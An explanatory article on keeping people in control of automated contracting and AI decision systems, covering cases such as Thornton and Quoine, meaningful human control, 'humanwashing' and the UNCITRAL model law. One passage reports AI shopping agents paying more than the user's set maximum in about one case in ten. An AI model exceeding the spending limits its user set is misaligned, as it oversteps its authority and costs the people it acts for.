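# Human control over automated contracts and AI decisions in law and commerce

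## How contracts and decisions came to be made without a person

Automated contracting is the use of computer systems to form or perform contracts. Examples include programs that reorder parts when stock runs low, websites that sell train tickets and algorithms that trade currencies. Related systems are used to make decisions about people, such as by scoring loan applicants, sorting insurance claims and ranking job candidates. Both kinds of system can now carry out binding or consequential acts without anyone having looked at the individual case. Legislators, courts and companies have proposed various ways to keep people in control of these systems.

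Much of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without a person necessarily reviewing them or stepping in. The word "necessarily" means the definition also covers systems that a person supervises, so the term doesn't specify how much control anyone has.

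### What a contract needs

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. One side makes an offer, a proposal to be bound on stated terms, and the other accepts it. According to *Smart legal contracts under English law*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, English law also requires consideration (each side gives or promises something in return), terms that are certain and complete, an intention to create legal relations, and any formalities that apply, such as a signed document. An order for 20 tonnes of steel plate at a stated price, for delivery on a stated day, meets these requirements once the supplier confirms it.

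Courts judge intention mostly by words and conduct. A merchant who signs an order form while privately hoping that the deal falls through has still agreed to it. So although a ticket machine has no state of mind, it can give the outward sign of agreement that courts look for, as long as a person or company has set it up to do so.

### From the coin slot to the AI agent

Coin-operated machines came first. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, cites a device described by the Greek mathematician Hero, in which a coin tripped a lever and released holy water in a temple. He also describes a clockwork bookshop built by Richard Carlile, a British bookseller of the 1820s who had been to prison and wanted to avoid a second term. The buyer turned a hand on a dial to the title he wanted and put in his money, and the book dropped down. Carlile argued that the contract was between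 the buyer and the machine and did not involve the publisher. The argument failed, and he and his employee were convicted of selling blasphemous literature.

English judges considered the contract law of such machines much later, in a dispute over a car park. In 1964 Francis Thornton drove up to an unattended garage, where a light turned from red to green and a machine issued a ticket. The small print on the ticket referred to conditions posted inside the building, and the garage relied on them after Thornton was injured in an accident when he came back for his car. In the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying or, in Thornton's case, by driving up to the light. On this view, the ticket came too late to add any terms.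 The other two judges agreed that the garage should lose but left open exactly when the contract was made.

Denning also noticed that replacing the clerk with a machine took away the customer's chance to refuse. A customer who dislikes the terms on a ticket can, at least in theory, hand it back to a clerk. When a machine issues the ticket, "He may protest to the machine, even swear at it", but it makes no difference.

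Electronic data interchange automated both the buyer's and the seller's side of a transaction by having companies' computers directly exchange standard business forms, such as purchase orders, acknowledgements and invoices. A retailer's computer can send an order and the supplier's computer can confirm it without a clerk handling either message. Companies can sign a framework agreement beforehand that sets the conditions for all future orders, so that people settle the terms and the computers fill in quantities and dates. Web shops later gave the public a version of this, with a human buyer and an automated seller. Shopping bots and connected devices that place their own orders followed.

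In 2007 the English High Court considered software that calculated insurance quotes, checked whether a risk met the insurer's criteria and issued the policy. The court treated the policy as binding even before the insurer knew it existed. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on that decision, and on Lord Denning's reasoning about a ticket machine, in a case where algorithms had made both the offer and the acceptance.

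The newest development is the AI agent, an automated system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. Calling it an agent does not make it one in law, where an agent is a person with authority to bind somebody else. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin compares AI agents with the algorithms that set air fares. An airline may not know the price of a seat when it sells it, but it chose the program that calculates the price. An AI agent, however, can settle on terms that nobody wrote a formula for.

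During the drafting of the model law, delegates noted that companies were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and on platforms with agreed rules. They expected AI to extend its use to complex negotiations between parties with no prior arrangement. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) describes automation as introducing a "disconnect" between the parties and their contractual actions that widens as systems grow more complex. The final guide omits that word but retains the concern that it may be hard to explain what an AI system did, or to trace the result to what any party wanted.

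### Smart contracts and their data feeds

Meanwhile, programmers were automating the performance of contracts. The computer scientist Nick Szabo introduced the term "smart contract" in the 1990s. His *Smart Contracts* defines one as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols the parties use to perform them. He called the vending machine its primitive ancestor and added that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied."

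In current usage, a smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that automatically carries out agreed steps when its conditions are met. A blockchain is a record that many computers in a network keep jointly, so that no single participant can rewrite it. Despite the name, a smart contract may have no legal agreement behind it. *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes three forms the agreement can take when there is one: an agreement in ordinary language that code performs, an agreement written wholly in code, and a mixture. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on the law of England and Wales, concluded that existing contract law could accommodate all three, though agreements wholly in code raise the hardest problems.

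One of those problems is deciding what a line of code means. The Law Commission proposed that courts ask what a person with knowledge and understanding of code would take the term to mean. It rejected treating whatever the program does as what the parties agreed, because code can behave in ways its users never intended. A judge would apply this test after the program has run, and whether a court can still correct the outcome depends on whether the smart contract is what Raskin calls weak or strong. A court can alter the outcome of a weak one relatively easily, but a strong one is prohibitively hard to revoke or change.

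Many smart contracts also depend on facts from outside the program, such as the market price of steel or the position of a ship, which are supplied by an external feed called an oracle. UNCITRAL distinguishes two uses of such changing data. It may form part of the terms, as when a contract sets the price at whatever a steel index shows on the day of delivery, or trigger an action, as when a fall in that index sets off a new order. Either way, the operator of the feed affects the deal without being a party to it, and a false reading can cause an incorrect payment before anyone notices.

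### Fixed rules and open-ended goals

A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. If a program orders 20 tonnes of plate from one supplier, at list price, whenever stock falls below 50 tonnes, anyone who reads that rule knows every order it can produce. A non-deterministic system produces outputs that fall within a range of probabilities, and its user cannot predict which one will appear in a given case. UNCITRAL adds that AI systems can pursue predefined objectives, whereas older software performs predefined actions. An agent set to keep a factory supplied at the lowest cost might change supplier, accept a later delivery in return for a discount, or commit its user to a minimum volume for a year, and the user cannot list all the possible actions beforehand.

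Fixed rules do not guarantee foreseeable results, as *Quoine* shows. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also the main trader supplying orders to its market. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update one program, which then stopped receiving prices from other exchanges. Fewer orders remained on the platform, and its software began closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, another trader, whose director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of the currency ether in case the order book was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled them the next day.

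Each program had done exactly what its programmers had written. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the contracts formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The court reasoned that by trading this way, the parties had chosen not to bargain for a chance to review the deals. A company that wants a person to review its contracts has to arrange that beforehand.

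After a failure of this kind, engineers can at least find the rule responsible and rewrite it. Failures in non-deterministic systems are harder to trace and fix. Gilbert + Tobin report an experiment in which AI agents shopped online for a phone. In about one case in ten, the agent paid substantially more than the user's maximum, and with a mid-range budget the share rose towards one in five. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but they illustrate a limit of testing. A company can learn how often an agent exceeds its budget without learning which order will exceed it. The company can, however, combine the two types of system, for instance by letting an AI negotiate freely up to a set sum and using a fixed rule to block any order above it.

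### Where a person can stand

A manufacturer might buy its steel through an AI agent. The agent reads the production schedule and stock records, asks several suppliers for quotations, bargains over price, grade and delivery date, and sends a purchase order. The suppliers' automated sales systems reply, some from fixed price lists and others using AI. When a supplier's system confirms the order, there is a contract that no employee of either company has seen. If the agent places 4,000 orders a month, checking each for five minutes would take more than 330 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

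A person can intervene in this process at four points. Before the agent acts, someone can decide which suppliers, grades and prices it may choose from. A buyer can then read the order before it goes out. While the steel is on the road and payments are falling due, someone can halt a delivery or withhold payment. Afterwards, someone can reject defective steel, claim a refund or change the agent's instructions. A person who intervenes later knows more about what the agent has done, but undoing it is usually more expensive.

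What the agent leaves for that person to do also matters. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A buyer still makes the decision when an agent only recommends an order, but not when it sends the order and notifies her afterwards.

Engineers and lawyers commonly distinguish three positions a person can have relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in information and acts on it. Under approval, or "in the loop", a person decides each action, so the agent drafts an order and waits for approval. Under monitoring, or "on the loop", the agent sends orders by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under supervision of results, or "over the loop", a person sets the aims and checks the totals. For example, a purchasing manager might read a monthly report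 on spending and late deliveries.

People in these positions catch different mistakes. An attentive approver would stop an order at ten times the usual price. Someone watching a stream of orders might miss it, and the manager would see only a rise in the month's spending. The manager is better placed to notice a slow drift towards one expensive supplier, because each order looks reasonable by itself and the drift shows only in the totals.

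Approval in particular depends on the approver's attention, which automation can weaken. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and look less hard for evidence against it. Because of this bias, a buyer may approve a faulty order that she would have questioned if a colleague had drafted it.

### Decisions about people

The manufacturer and its suppliers have all chosen to trade by machine, but a loan applicant has usually made no such choice. A credit-scoring system takes data on her debts and payment history and produces a number, which the lender uses to grant or refuse the loan. If the lender refuses, she has no contract to enforce, so contract law offers her little and she has to rely on data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Some of these rules apply specifically to solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human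 takes a meaningful part. UNCITRAL's model law also keeps the two fields apart. It covers the formation and performance of contracts, and gives way to laws on personal data, AI governance and consumers.

The fields overlap in places. UNCITRAL lists the automated rejection of an insurance claim as an example of a contractual action. If the policyholder is a steel company, the dispute is mostly about what the policy covers. But the same rejection is also a decision about people when it goes to a family whose house has burned down, and in some countries they may be entitled to have a person review it. The purpose of human control changes too. The steel buyer wants a person in place to protect its own money, whereas the family needs a person who works for the insurer to protect them.

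The first question is whether a spending limit, an approval step, a stop button or a right to a human decision changes what happens, or only records a person's name. The second is who will exercise these controls. Catching a system's mistakes requires someone who knows steel contracts or credit files well, and companies are now automating much of the routine work in which buyers, lawyers and loan officers used to learn this.

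## What makes human control meaningful

Meaningful human control is control by a person who has the knowledge, time, authority and practical power to change what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Philosophers and engineers later applied it to self-driving cars and other civilian systems.

### From weapons to civil systems

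By 2013 the British government had promised parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared that promise with a Ministry of Defence document. According to the ministry, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without human authorisation, if its software had properly assessed the legal principles. If both statements could be true, the government's promise of "human control" guaranteed very little.

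Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator would need information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, and would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. The group rejected the idea that setting a mission's parameters is enough, because somebody sets them for even the most autonomous weapon. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

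As the phrase spread, people often left out what the control was supposed to be over. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three readings: control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The same ambiguity applies to the steel buyer, a manufacturer that can switch its purchasing agent off but may have no control over how the agent picks suppliers or over each order it places.

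Diplomats have not settled the matter either. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its draft *Rolling Text* (2025), while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) kept the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). NPR reported in *Killer robots* (2026) that in November 2026 governments gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which may or may not be binding.

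In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did much to extend the standard from military to civil uses. They reasoned that transport accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. They also thought that the standard should vary with the setting, so that a robot in a hospital has to respond more closely to a user's distress than one in a shop. By that logic, an automated purchasing agent needs less supervision than a missile, because a bad steel order mostly costs money, which the parties can often repay.

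### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the older question of when a person is responsible for her actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in trouble in the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour comes from his own mind but doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

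Their version of the first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the result. Judging this means asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that correctly labelled new pictures of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

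A purchasing agent can have the same flaw. It may have bought sound steel for a year only because every supplier was honest. To find out whether it tracks the company's concern for quality, someone has to check what it would do with a forged test certificate. The agent's orders must also change when the company's reasons do, for example if the company decides to buy plate for pressure vessels only from mills it has inspected.

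*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft, and the more distant purposes behind them. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track those purposes. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to get the lowest price, and the agent moves all its orders to one cheap mill. The agent has followed the instruction at every step, but the company wanted low prices to keep its factory running, and a strike at that mill would now close the factory.

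Tracking requires human reasons but does not specify whose. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would include the traffic rules but not a driver's private interpretation of them. In a factory, the purchasing department may want cheap steel while the production manager wants it delivered early, and nobody can say whether the agent tracks the right reasons until the company has ranked the two. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because she is in control of it.

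Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person who helped to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed, but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. A pilot may likewise be responsible for failing to check, before take-off, whether the aircraft's systems would let him do his duty in an emergency. The designers have a duty to make that check possible.

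Tracing can fail even when no one intends harm. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. A software vendor and a purchasing manager could easily end up in the same position. The vendor might know that its agent misreads unusual delivery terms, while the manager is confident that it doesn't.

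Together, the two conditions set a demanding standard but give little practical guidance. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) leaves it to each field to specify which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet both conditions.

### Four conditions

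A company can get further by asking whether the person it has put in charge has the knowledge, time and power to intervene. The tracing condition and Article 36's demand for information both require that she have knowledge. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that having an operator somewhere "in the kill chain" is too loose a test, because the operator often has limited information, little time to decide, and biases that the display itself can induce. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that a person can intervene only if she both recognises the need and has the causal influence to act on it. In a workplace, an employee has that influence only if she has permission to act and a means of acting that works.

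Each of the resulting four conditions can fail while the other three hold:

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enough information and expertise to recognise a mistake | A buyer has an hour for each order and can reject any of them, but her screen omits the steel grade, and the agent has chosen one that the factory cannot weld. |
| Time | Long enough to use that knowledge before the action takes effect | An expert buyer sees the full order and may cancel it, but it goes out ten seconds after it appears. |
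| Authority | Permission to act on her own judgment | A clerk spots a wrong quantity hours before the deadline and has a working cancel button, but company rules forbid her to press it. |
| Power | A means of acting that changes the outcome | A director finds a false delivery record a day before payment is due and may block any payment, but the smart contract that will pay the supplier has no stop function. |

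Authority and power are easy to confuse because a senior employee usually has both. Authority is permission to intervene, and power is the ability to do so. A clerk might be able to stop an order without being allowed to, and a director might be allowed to stop a payment but have no way of doing it.

The test leaves out motivation, which tracing partly covers. A buyer who meets all four conditions may still approve everything because she thinks the software is somebody else's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat training as part of the design of a system, and doubt that a legal duty alone will make people feel responsible for what a machine does.

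### Responsibility, transparency and a person to talk to

Being responsible for an outcome means having to answer for it, and the law can assign responsibility to someone who had no control. A company may have to pay for an order that none of its employees saw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of civil liability require only a causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act otherwise. Someone can also have control without legal responsibility. For example, a technician at a hosting company might be able to shut down the purchasing agent but owe the steel buyer nothing.

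Transparency contributes to knowledge but not to the other three conditions. A complete log of last month's orders lets the purchasing manager see exactly how the agent overpaid, but only after the company has received and paid for the steel.

A right to speak to a human protects the person subject to the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) observes that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, and less on whether the person subject to the decision can question it. A refused borrower may reach an employee who reads the refusal aloud but can't change it. Conversely, a lender's risk department may have excellent control over its scoring system and never speak to a borrower.

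### Three hard cases

A loan officer who confirms 300 credit scores in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. She has authority, because the bank's rules let her depart from the score, and power, because no loan goes out until she confirms the score. But she does not have time to read a file with bank statements and an explanation of a missed payment. If the screen shows only the score, she also lacks knowledge.

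The bank might reply that most files are easy. If she spends half a minute on each of 280 files, she has 17 minutes for each of the other 20, which may be enough for real control over those. Whether she has control overall then depends on how the bank picks the 20. If it picks applicants whose scores are near the cut-off, the score still decides the other cases, and she will never look closely at someone whom the system has confidently but wrongly placed far below the cut-off.

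**A manager sets the purchasing agent's limits but does not see individual orders.** Article 36 would not accept this arrangement for weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the scholar Mark Roorda's opposing view that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying a weapon, even when nobody takes part in the attack itself. They agree that control does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand what they are deploying.

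The same doubt applies to the manager. She controls the range of possible orders if she understands what her limits still allow. She may have capped each order at a sensible sum but overlooked the total. If the agent then overpays by €200 on each of 4,000 orders in a month, the company loses €800,000 without any limit being breached. Either way, she does not control individual orders. The company may reasonably accept that for routine steel purchases, but if a lender handled loan applications this way, no person would have considered any individual applicant's case.

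**An engineer may be able to halt a system without knowing when she should.** She has the authority, the means and enough time to act, but her screen shows only whether the servers are running and messages are arriving. An order at ten times the market price looks like any other valid message, so she can protect the company from a crash but not from a bad bargain.

This problem killed hospital patients in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes six known accidents with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine. When a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, as if it had delivered none. Technicians then gave further doses. Their only sign that anything was wrong was that patients said they felt pain.

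An automatic alarm would help the engineer only with errors that its designer foresaw. A steel buyer who watches the prices and can phone her might be a better remedy.

### "Human in the loop" as a label

A company could call the loan officer, and less plausibly the engineer, a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to this use of the phrase. They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage it does. One typical definition they cite requires only human input "at some level", which almost any system could satisfy.

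They explain that the phrase "in the loop" mixes two meanings. In early research on remotely operated machines, sensors sent information to a controller and instructions went back to the motors, so a person in that loop could steer. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. A company can therefore give an employee information and let customers assume that she has control.

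Wilson and colleagues note that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may avoid them by adding a person to the process. They also quote the technology policy researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

*Humanwashing* argues from earlier research and does not count how often companies misuse the label. It also claims that decision systems contain no real loop, which fits credit scoring better than purchasing, where an agent sends an offer, reads the supplier's reply and adjusts its next offer. But its practical advice applies to both. When told that a system has a human in the loop, one should ask whether that person helps train it or takes part in its decisions, what effect she has on those decisions, and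 what evidence there is of that effect.

### The person who takes the blame

A nominal controller can do harm beyond giving false reassurance. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, such a person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

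One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission criticised the plant's systemic failings but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers blamed human error.

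The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. The local police chief nonetheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had a brake pedal and may have been looking away from the road, so she was not powerless. Elish objects that attention shifted to her and away from the people who had designed the arrangement.

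Elish discusses public blame, not legal liability, and she chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 accidents, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of investigation.

The objection still applies strongly to the loan officer. If the bank is found to have refused hundreds of good applicants, the files will show her name and her click on each refusal. The bank may discipline her and keep the scoring system. Adding her to the process would then have made matters worse, because the bank could blame her instead of fixing the score. Before holding a reviewer personally accountable, a company should have to show that she had the knowledge, time, authority and power to do better.

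### Control spread over an organisation

Few employees will meet all four conditions for a system that places thousands of orders. The usual reply is that several people can meet them together. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a task that an organisation can divide. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and responds in part to the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Some people correct single outputs as they appear. Others study the system's behaviour over weeks and retrain or redesign it, and compliance staff enforce the law and the company's contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy.

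This solves part of the problem with the manager and the engineer. A steel buyer can recognise an absurd price, the engineer can halt the agent, and the manager can read the monthly totals. Together they have everything the four conditions require.

The company needs more than a list of people to form a chain. Gaube and colleagues insist that the organisation explicitly allocate each task, and they warn of an "illusion of human control" where people have responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The company has to show that somebody is looking for each serious kind of error, and that a warning reaches a person who has the authority and ability to act on it before the damage is done. At 4,000 orders a month, the agent sends about 23 each working hour, so if the buyer's warning takes two hours to reach the engineer, about 45 more orders will have gone out.

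In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders, each group had part of what control requires, but the system was still outside meaningful human control because no individual both understood its limits and felt responsible for its use. A company can divide the work of watching and stopping its agent, but the example suggests that at least one person must also understand how the parts fit together and accept responsibility for the result.

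The company can also test the arrangement by slipping a faulty order into the agent's output, with the supplier's consent, and measuring how long someone takes to notice and cancel it.

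## Who is bound by what an automated system does

Attribution is the legal rule that treats an automated system's action as the action of a particular person or company. When a manufacturer's automated purchasing agent orders steel, the law regards the manufacturer as having ordered it. The manufacturer can therefore lose money when the agent makes a mistake, and without that risk it would have little reason to pay people to watch the agent.

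Whoever bears the loss from a mistaken order tends to do the checking. Suppose the manufacturer's agent usually orders 20 tonnes of steel plate at €800 a tonne, and one day it orders 200. If the manufacturer has to honour the order, it owes €160,000 instead of €16,000 and will probably resell most of the plate at a loss, so it has good reason to cap the agent's orders or have a buyer look at the large ones. If the law let the manufacturer cancel, the supplier would bear the cost of the steel it had already cut, and suppliers would start telephoning customers to confirm large orders.

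This control is indirect, because attributing an agent's actions to the manufacturer does not require it to run the agent in any particular way. If checking orders costs €3,000 a month and prevents €2,000 of losses, a sensible company will accept the losses. That does little harm when the company is risking its own money. But a bank's own losses give it too little reason to check its refusals, because wrongly refusing a good borrower loses the bank only the profit on one loan, while the borrower may lose the chance to buy a house.

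### The UN model law

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law on Automated Contracting to all states. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same applies to a single action under a contract, such as a termination notice.

An order therefore doesn't need human review to be valid, and a steel order that nobody read can be as valid as one that a director signed. Courts may still reject it on other grounds, and UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) gives the example of a contract that requires a person to carry out the action. A manufacturer that wants unread orders to have no effect can agree on that with its suppliers.

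The model law also does not require anyone to supervise the system; Article 2 leaves that question to other law. A company might therefore breach a statutory duty of human oversight and still have a valid contract, unless the statute also invalidates the contract.

Article 7 determines who an automated system's action is attributed to. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding this, in a framework contract or by accepting a trading platform's rules. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

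It may be unclear who the user is, such as when a software company hosts the agent or a consultancy runs it. UNCITRAL looks for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and how the parties usually deal with each other. By most of these tests, a manufacturer that subscribes to a hosted agent to buy steel is the user, because it sets the agent's limits and receives the steel. The manufacturer does not need to know about the particular order.

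The party to whom an order is attributed may not be the one who finally pays. If a software fault caused the order, the manufacturer may have a claim against the software company under their contract. The model law does not affect that claim, and the supplier does not have to wait for its outcome.

Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover breaches of contract too, so a supplier cannot excuse a late delivery solely because its software failed to book a lorry. Delegates had considered requiring a system's operator to ensure that the system complied with the law. They chose the narrower rule after shifting their focus to the contracting parties, since the operator may be an outside company.

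### Where these rules apply

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview of the countries that have adopted its texts, dated 1 September 2026, covers eleven model laws but not the one on automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2026). It therefore records no enactment of that law, although a country could have legislated without appearing there. By comparison, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by the time UNCITRAL adopted the new one.

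Some countries may adopt the rules through the Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade, which also needs national legislation to take effect. The 2025 model law includes automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the model law's aim as helping Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

American law reached much the same position as Article 5 a generation earlier. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated tool, and the name does not imply that it is an agent in law. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary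 intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives companies less help than individuals with mistakes in automated transactions. Section 10 lets an individual undo her own mistake in dealing with an electronic agent that gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, provided she acts promptly and returns what she received. A company whose software made the mistake cannot use that rule. It may avoid the effect of the mistake if it had agreed with the other company on a security procedure for detecting errors, it followed the procedure, and the other company would have caught the error by following it too. Otherwise, it must rely on the general law of mistake.

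### Ten times the usual order

Article 8 of the UN model law deals directly with unexpected actions, but it is optional. Some delegates thought that existing contract law was enough and that a new rule might disturb it. The article also departs from the principle of treating automated and human contracting alike. The manufacturer can invoke Article 8 if the agent orders 200 tonnes, but not if a clerk types 200 into an email.

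Suppose the agent misreads a stock record and orders 200 tonnes, and the supplier's automated system confirms the order within seconds. Under Article 7 the order is the manufacturer's. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 8 stops the supplier from relying on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

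The first condition depends on what a company in the manufacturer's position could have expected at the time, not on whether its purchasing manager was surprised. A court would consider the kind of contract, the parties' past dealings and any available information about the system. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that, had the party known of it from the start, would have led it to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An order for more plate than the factory can store fits that description. But if the agent had misread stock records twice that spring and the manufacturer had left it running, the manufacturer could have expected a third mistake and would have to honour the order.

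The second condition depends on the supplier. One supplier has delivered 20 tonnes every fortnight for three years. Its drivers know that the yard holds about 60 tonnes, and its software has flagged the order as abnormal. It had reason to notice, so both conditions are met and it cannot demand payment for the 200 tonnes. Other contract law determines whether a contract for the usual 20 tonnes survives.

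Another supplier is a wholesaler that has never dealt with the manufacturer and often sells 200 tonnes at a time. The order was just as unexpected for the manufacturer, but the wholesaler had no reason to suspect this. Only the first condition is met, so the manufacturer must take the steel or pay damages, unless it can rely on the law of mistake.

Even the regular supplier can argue that an unusual order is not always unexpected, because customers sometimes win a large contract and need ten times as much steel. A phone call would have settled the matter, and Article 8 gives the supplier a reason to make one.

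The article is harder to apply when nobody at the supplier saw the order. UNCITRAL refers to what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. The regular supplier loses if a court imagines that person reading the order, but may win if the court imagines someone who has left the reading to software. Under the second approach, a company could improve its legal position by removing the software's warnings. Courts would prevent this by asking what checks a reasonable supplier would have built in.

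AI agents also complicate the first condition, because a manufacturer may know how often its agent makes mistakes without knowing which order will be wrong. The supplier would argue that the manufacturer accepted the risk, and the manufacturer would reply that it could not have expected this particular order. The guide's wording favours the manufacturer because it refers to the particular action at the time it is carried out. But the guide's starting principle is that the user bears the risk of its system's output, which obviously includes a known error rate.

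### The law of mistake in *Quoine*

Without Article 8, a company has to rely on existing law, which may be of little help, as *Quoine* shows. Quoine cancelled B2C2's trades, which were made at about 250 times the market price, and defended the cancellation partly by arguing unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a court may release a party that contracted by mistake if the other party knew of the mistake or, in some cases, should have known, particularly if that other party behaved unfairly.

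No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. A four-judge majority chose the programmer's. The law firm RPC explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* that the court thought the programmer's knowledge relevant because algorithms are bound by the parameters the programmer sets.

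The majority's test has two parts, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The programmer must have known, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and he must have acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial court considered the programmer's state of mind only at the time he wrote the software, but the appeal court extended the period to when the contract was made. As the Singapore Law Review explains, a trader who learns of the other side's mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it can therefore lose the deal.

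B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, passed this test. The majority found that he had not foreseen the combination of failures that led to the trades. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he had written the extreme prices into his program in 2016 to protect B2C2 in an uncertain market. The Asia Law Network points to an email he sent with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests he was not hoping to keep a windfall quietly.

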